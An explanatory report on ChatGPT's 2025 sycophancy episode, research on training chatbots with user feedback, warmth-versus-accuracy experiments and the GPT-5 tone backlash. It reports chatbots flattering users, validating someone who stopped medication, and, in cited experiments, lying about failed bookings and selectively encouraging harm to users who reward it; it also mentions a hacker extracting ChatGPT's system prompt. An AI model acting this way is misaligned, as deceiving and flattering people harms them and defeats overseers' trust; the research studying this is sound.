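Much of the flattery was mild. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalled that when she asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her her ideas were second-rate.

Other answers were absurd. One Reddit user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", in a reply that Willison (2025) quoted in a post on April 30. The user said it also recommended investing $30,000. CNN (2025) reported that another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT answered that this showed what the user valued and was not "wrong".

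One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you," and said it honored their journey. Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on this case when the BBC asked. Nolan described ChatGPT responding "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

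People post the strangest answers they get, and some of these users were plainly testing the model or joking. Screenshots also don't show a user's custom instructions or saved memories. The examples show that ChatGPT could answer this way, but not how often it did. OpenAI accepted that the problem was real, and wrote on May 2 that besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

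### The system prompt before and after

OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got the model to reveal it before and after Sunday's change. Willison (2025) compared the two versions on April 29. The old one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, keep the conversation natural and show "genuine curiosity". It also included the line about matching the user's "vibe" that someone had posted in the OpenAI forum thread about excessive emojis.

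OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to "engage warmly yet honestly" and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It also told the model to be direct and professional. OpenAI still wanted warmth in the new prompt, so it was trying to remove the flattery without making ChatGPT cold.

OpenAI later confirmed that the old prompt's line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and Willison noted reports that the line had been there for much longer. It had seemed an obvious cause because a model that matches the mood of someone excited about a bad idea will sound excited too. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also seemed to support this explanation when he wrote that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects".

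Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, changing the prompt alone can't easily remove the behavior, because it is part of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that trying to train the behavior away is also risky, because the model might only learn to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious".

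### What OpenAI thought had gone wrong

OpenAI stated as fact that the update combined the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes involving memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. It was less sure of other parts of its explanation.

OpenAI was less certain how these changes produced the flattery. Its "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" once combined. It believed, but did not claim to have proved, that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, and it said users' ratings had "likely" amplified the effect. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Outsiders could not check this account because OpenAI did not disclose the weights or explain what the primary signal measured.

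Another invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

frank = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering = 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

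The flattering answer scores higher once the weight of the thumbs signal, *w*, exceeds 0.375. If OpenAI gave the signal a weight of 0.25, the frank answer would still score higher, at 0.70 to 0.60.

Now suppose that another change makes the primary signal more lenient, raising its score for the flattering answer from 0.5 to 0.65. Without the thumbs signal, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.65. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by about 0.71 to 0.70. The more lenient primary signal has lowered the tipping point for the thumbs signal's weight from 0.375 to about 0.23, so the previously safe weight of 0.25 is now too high. Testing either change alone would not have revealed this problem.

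Later reporting put more of the blame on user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story that the blogger ziyunli quoted in part, described a related practice. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, and ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Employees called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but GPT-4o was a success with users. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

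If users' choices were already shaping GPT-4o before OpenAI added the thumbs signal, that might help explain why the March version was flattering too.

Ratings from users may be especially likely to reward flattery. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quoted John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, a novelist has more reason than a paid judge to prefer the kinder of two critiques of the novel. Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o could then score well too easily by pleasing people.

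### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Employees called the April version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it did better than the other candidates in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behavior, also looked good.

The main objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

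In its own account in May, OpenAI described a weaker warning. It wrote that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some felt the model was "slightly" off. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it in the formal review. The employees' version still suggests that OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before the release.

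The testers had no score to support their view. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot copies the user's mood or manner, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company was still developing a sycophancy test, while its rival Anthropic had created one in 2022. Lambert thought AI researchers naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling, particularly when they have so many that the set seems complete. OpenAI later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

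Users in the trial liked the model, but others hated it within days. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, compared it to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it won taste tests, and that customers soon rejected, demanding the old one back. She suggested that a flattering answer may win a comparison, but that people grow sick of flattery when it is everywhere. Goldman's experience with her outline fits this explanation.

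Piper's explanation is incomplete, because users in the trial also returned to ChatGPT more often. Perhaps the trial ended before they got tired of the praise. Or perhaps most people did like HH, and the ones who hated it were more likely to post about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attributed the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users".

But a popular model can still be harmful. The user who had stopped taking medication might well have given ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up, so OpenAI needed another way to tell that the answer was bad.

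Commentators also disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Nolan thought the flattery was probably a result of optimizing for engagement. Lambert knew respected people in AI who believed that OpenAI had done it deliberately, but he considered it a mistake in training and evaluation. People who shape models' behavior at the leading companies had told him that they weren't thinking about user retention. But more frequent return visits counted in HH's favor in the A/B test, so OpenAI could have selected a more engaging and more flattering model without anyone intending it to flatter users.

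### Experiments with training on user feedback

Researchers had demonstrated a more extreme form of this danger five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, not the pairs that direct preference optimization requires. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

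In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but its booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed it had made the booking, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

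The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognize them from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. An A/B test that looked only at average ratings could miss this completely, because the model would treat 98% of users well and the rest would like its harmful responses.

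Safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from traveling. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models. A company could therefore add a sycophancy test to its release process, as OpenAI promised to do, and still miss behavior that appears only with certain users.

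Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad answers. Their experiments show what training can do if some users reward such answers, but they do not measure how many people actually do.

Meta tested something similar on real users of its chatbot, Meta AI, who can react to answers with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety but a different weight on hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

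| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one answer in a thousand got a heart, so the 28% increase meant roughly 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

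The goodbyes were unintended. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. HH had the opposite fault and tried too hard to keep people talking. Training on approval can exaggerate whatever tends to accompany a good rating, so it does not always make a chatbot clingy.

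The reward model was still useful for forecasting, as its scores for ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts each version got from users. But it also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. Han and colleagues recommended using it to vet new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

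In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), researchers at Meta concluded that predictions of thumbs-ups, or of whether a user would continue a conversation, were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers above useful clarifying questions. Users also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and the researchers linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Ratings also varied by activity, so a reward model could score an answer by whether it came from a romantic role-play, for example, rather than by its quality. After a failed trial, the team used these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. This optimizes the model less strongly for the predictions, although best-of-*n* sampling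 can also amplify a bias.

Other recent work has tried to explain the problem or find better signals. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on human preferences can increase a model's agreement with users' false beliefs. This definition of sycophancy is narrower than OpenAI's and would exclude much of the empty praise in April. The method in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behavior over different periods, whereas Han and colleagues predicted one reaction. A developer can then see which behavior a model is exploiting and reward or penalize that behavior separately.

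### OpenAI's promises and what followed

On April 29, OpenAI promised to let users choose among default personalities and said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave by default. On May 2, it promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try an early "alpha" version. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

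OpenAI visibly kept some of these promises. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic, and by November users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The new system prompt of January 2026 was the kind of small update OpenAI had promised to disclose, and the Model Spec test scenarios of March 2026 were consistent with its promise to measure its models' behavior better.

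OpenAI's promise to block releases is much harder to check, because the public may never hear about a version the company holds back.

Later events give more reason to doubt that OpenAI became less dependent on short-term approval. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The goals in the accompanying memo included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reports that Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in December that called for "better use of user signals". Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena.

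Tangermann interpreted the memo as a decision to rely more on user feedback even at the risk of more sycophancy. But "better use" could also mean filtering out ratings that reward flattery or giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. Still, daily use and users' preferences between answers were also the measures on which HH had done well in April.

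## What experiments say about warmth, accuracy and approval

In April 2025 OpenAI told ChatGPT to be both warm and honest. People often manage both, but they also soften bad news and tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. Language models learn from what people write, so a model trained to sound kind might also learn to tell white lies. Researchers have since tested whether this happens and whether people prefer the resulting answers.

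### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher described the best-known of these experiments in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The Oxford Internet Institute researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. These contained 3,667 answers and covered factual questions, creative writing, coding, advice and requests the chatbot had refused. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as if the user's "closest and most supportive friend" had written it. They instructed it to show empathy, reassure the user, write informally, say "we" and validate the user's feelings, while keeping every fact, adding little length and using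 no emojis.

The researchers trained five models on the rewritten answers: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They used supervised fine-tuning, which is the first step of OpenAI's post-training. Each model's warmth rose substantially over the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the researchers compared the version after two passes with the original. Their warmth score was based on how much more likely a text was to follow phrases such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

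Both versions then answered questions with known answers. The original models got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the test, and the warm versions did worse on all four.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

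Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that training models to be warmer raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after allowing for differences between models and tests. The rises of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are well above this average.

One question was whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. The warm version of the larger Llama model began its answer with "I'm so glad you reached out" and then wrote that many such foods can contain it. The user had not suggested this, so the model was not simply agreeing.

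### Sad users and false beliefs

People who turn to a chatbot for comfort often say how they feel, so the researchers added a personal remark to each question. Remarks about emotions widened the gap between the warm and original models to 8.87 points. Sadness had the largest effect, with a gap of 11.9 points, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. The gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

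In another version of the test, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models also made more errors in this version, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than theirs. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one says it is sorry to hear that and agrees that the Earth is flat.

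### Ruling out other explanations

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked in several ways whether the extra errors were due to warmth.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Warm answers averaged 734 characters instead of 877, and short answers were slightly more likely to be wrong, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

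The most important check was to train three of the models to be cold. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold answers by stripping the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts lost or distorted in the first rewriting would have been wrong or missing in the cold answers too. Yet the cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, with between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer. The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version more gently to keep it stable.

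They also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training. Accuracy often fell, but by less and not as consistently.

### What this means for ChatGPT

GPT-4o was one of the five models, but the experiment does not show that warmth caused ChatGPT to make more mistakes. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, which might prevent the loss of accuracy if it rewards correct answers. It might also worsen the loss if some rewards come from users who like agreement, as OpenAI believed had happened in April 2025.

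The size of the effect in everyday use is also unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues noted that messages combining sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare. But they trained the models on ordinary conversations, and developers of companionship apps might use far more emotional ones.

Their definition of warmth also matters, because the rewriting instructions included validating the user's feelings, and a model might easily go from "it makes sense that you feel that way" to "you're right". A friend can be affectionate without saying either. The researchers suggested training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they did not test this.

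### Can a model be warm without the errors?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disputed the Oxford conclusion. They argued that the training conversations were so unlike the test questions that training on them could lower scores whatever the tone. To test this, they trained three small models on 15,870 shared ChatGPT conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. The table averages the three models' scores.

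| Test | Before training | After training on original answers | After training on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Both kinds of training did similar damage, so warmth explains little of it in these models. This is hard to reconcile with the Oxford models that stayed accurate after cold training. Part of the reason may be that the cold-trained Oxford models were larger and trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Shi and colleagues also had little chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy in one of their models, Llama, because it resisted the user's opinion only 3.7% of the time before any training.

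In a second experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples from the same sources as the test questions. This time the warm models stayed within three points of their original scores on all three tests in the table, probably partly because they had been trained on similar questions.

However, all three warm models did worse on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without that pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%.

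Matching the tone to the task worked better. Shi and colleagues trained other versions to be direct about mathematics, firm about false claims and warm only when giving emotional support. Honesty fell less in Llama and DeepSeek, and rose to 51% in Qwen. Prompting GPT-4o mini produced a similar pattern. Telling it to be warm everywhere lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62%, but telling it to be warm only about emotional matters produced its best score of the eight prompts they tried.

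Warm training did help Llama answer medical questions that came with an emotional remark. Adding such a remark lowered the original model's accuracy from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The warm version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%.

Newer and larger models can also be less sycophantic without becoming cold. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user who pressed eight chatbots over ten-turn conversations. A second AI model judged whether each chatbot had been sycophantic and, separately, whether it had failed to respond properly to what the user shared, for example by ignoring or exaggerating the user's distress. The table gives failure rates for two of the chatbots under three system prompts.

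| System prompt | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: poor support | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be accurate and supportive | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

Putting accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy but made the models much colder. Asking for both accuracy and warmth removed most of the sycophancy with no loss of support. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere. They found that 94% of the sycophancy failures their judge cited came after the chatbot's first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them.

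### Agreement and tone affect people differently

A model's tone and opinions may change together in training, but researchers can vary them separately by writing the answers themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in one of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science.

The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. When given requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behavior, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

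In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, they chatted with an AI model about a real conflict of their own. The table compares people who got the supportive replies with those who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to apologize or make amends |
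|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

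Tone made no significant difference to either result in the table. Replies that took the user's side distorted the user's judgment about as much in a neutral tone as in a friendly one, and making a critical reply friendlier did not undo its benefit. Cheng and colleagues concluded that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve the problem. The result also suggests that OpenAI would not have to make ChatGPT cold to avoid this kind of harm.

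People still preferred the supportive replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the AI model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. A company that chose between models using ratings and return visits would have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments, though, compared supportive replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The experiments also measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later made up with the other person.

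### How strong is the preference?

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and gave every version the same instructions on tone. In one study, 500 people tried a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without knowing which was which. A majority (54.6%) preferred the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

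More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini with its ordinary manner, one that put accuracy first, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people talked with the model about subjects such as the four-day workweek. In another, 198 people used its feedback to improve two emails.

Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated neither sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

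Tone may partly explain the low ratings for the accurate version, since people may dislike coldness more than corrections. Naveed and Fain had told this version to stay respectful, but the FIGS results suggest that prompts emphasizing accuracy also tend to make models colder.

Users seem to distinguish enthusiasm from flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides what people perceive as sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic, the chatbots' scores differed much more on uncritical agreement (2.17 standard deviations) than on excitement (0.46).

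### Effects over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory between conversations.

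These benefits did not carry over into participants' relationships with other people. Those in the sycophantic group felt no better understood by others than those in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The researchers suggest that friends and family seemed less understanding compared with the chatbot. The difference in satisfaction is small and came from an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

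OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied emotional use of ChatGPT itself a year earlier. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes two studies, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account.

In the first study, OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for signs of empathy, affection or support in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and surveyed some users. The vast majority of conversations showed none. Even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group had many emotional conversations, and that group was much more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Averages across all users could easily hide any harm or benefit to these people.

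The second was the month-long randomized trial with 981 participants. The researchers assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They tracked loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, which is evidence against the idea that a friendlier manner is harmful in itself. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. People who used voice briefly tended to have better well-being, while those who used it for long periods each day tended to have worse well-being.

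Longer overall daily use was also associated with worse outcomes. Nolan (2025), in *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, reported this as a possible effect of the chatbot, but the researchers had not assigned people to use it for longer or shorter times. Participants who tended to become attached in relationships, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, were also more likely to have bad outcomes.

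*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people that controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior. A moderate setting was the most appealing and created the most attachment. Over four weeks, people's desire to keep using the chatbot diverged from their enjoyment of it, so return visits may be a poor measure of enjoyment. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

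### Liking an answer, its accuracy and its later effects

These experiments measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people liked an answer, whether it was right, and whether they were better off later. A woman who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel with her sister might like being told she did nothing wrong, but the answer may be mistaken if she left out half the story. Whether it helped her depends on what happens between the sisters over the following months.

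Warmth, accuracy and approval don't always conflict. An answer can be kind, accurate and well liked, and a blunt answer can be wrong. An accurate answer can also make no practical difference. In Naveed and Fain's email study, people enjoyed the accurate version of the chatbot less, but their final drafts were equally good whichever version they used.

Approval, accuracy and users' well-being each need separate evidence, and a thumbs-up measures only approval. Checking accuracy requires a known answer or an expert, and many personal questions have neither. To find out whether people are better off, researchers have to follow them for weeks and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

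## August 2025: GPT-5 seems cold and users ask for GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, a little over three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. It had trained the new model to flatter people less, and its measurements suggested this had worked. But many users found GPT-5 cold, and a day after the launch Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan.

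### What OpenAI wanted from GPT-5's manner

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the launch post, describes the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis and more thoughtful follow-ups. OpenAI still wanted users to feel they were chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence".

OpenAI's stopgap against sycophancy in April had been a new system prompt, but for GPT-5 it changed the training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those people have with ChatGPT, and used the score as a reward signal. It also trained GPT-5 on examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, teaching it not to.

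OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that might draw out a sycophantic answer. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, standard model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning model | 0.040 |

The launch post also reports this result, as a fall from 14.5% of replies to less than 6%. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the unusually bad version it had withdrawn in April.

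In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was also less common in a random sample of answers, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI did not say how common it had been before, so a 69% fall could mean from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

The later tests may also have overstated the improvement if they used a grader similar to the one used in training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for low sycophancy scores, and a model can learn to score well with a particular grader.

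OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy "can come with reductions in user satisfaction", but said GPT-5's other gains would keep conversations good. It gave no satisfaction figures in the post.

### From the launch to GPT-4o's return

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and seven other models in ChatGPT. Willison pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period, and that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as GPT-5 arrived. Existing conversations continued with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, so people could return to an old chat and find that it sounded different. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software.

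OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing among models with names like o3 and o4-mini. Altman had called the old menu a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Willison thought the menu had led many people to stay with GPT-4o, the default, and miss a year of better models. In GPT-5, a program called a router chose the quick model or the slower reasoning model to answer each message.

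On Friday, August 8, Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reports that the most common subject was GPT-4o. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an evocative image and said OpenAI was working on something. In another reply, he promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and said the company would monitor their usage before deciding how long to keep it.

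GPT-4o came back over the weekend, though Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* notes that Plus subscribers first had to find a setting called "show legacy models". On Tuesday, August 12, OpenAI put it back in the main menu for all paid users, while free users still had only GPT-5. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. OpenAI removed it six months later, with about two weeks' notice.

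### The warmer GPT-5 of August 15

In a post quoted by The Independent, Altman also promised to give GPT-5 itself a warmer personality, but one "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone on August 15, saying users had found the first version "too reserved and professional". The model would now make small acknowledgments such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly recognize the user's circumstances. OpenAI expected people to find the differences subtle.

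OpenAI distinguished this from sycophancy, which it now defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". Its launch post a week earlier had defined sycophantic as "excessively flattering or agreeable". The new definition leaves out agreement, although Cheng and colleagues later found that taking the user's side distorted people's judgment regardless of tone. Under either definition, "Good question" is harmless when the question is good, but it is uninformative if the model writes it every time.

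Some users had preferred GPT-5 as it was. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes Mark Valorian, who wrote on X, "I do not want it to pretend to be human." He asked OpenAI not to make a silent majority suffer for a vocal minority, though he was guessing that such a majority existed. Another user, Gosucoder, complained that the change favored people who become attached to AI over those who use it as a tool. Futurism objected that OpenAI was giving in to people hooked on sycophancy, which had contributed to some users' delusions.

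OpenAI reported that the warmer version was no more sycophantic than the first GPT-5 on the same internal tests, but it published no scores. OpenAI later found other serious faults in the August 15 version. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares that version with an October 3 update trained to respond better to people in distress. The table gives the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies.

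| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. It also gave no results for the August 7 version, so the added warmth may not have caused the low scores. But a model could evidently do acceptably on OpenAI's sycophancy tests and still answer badly when someone was becoming dependent on it.

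The argument about tone continued after the update. In November, OpenAI described the next version of its most used model as "warmer by default" in its announcement, *GPT-5.1*.

### What people were complaining about

GPT-5's tone was only one of several things that changed on August 7, and the complaints often mixed them together.

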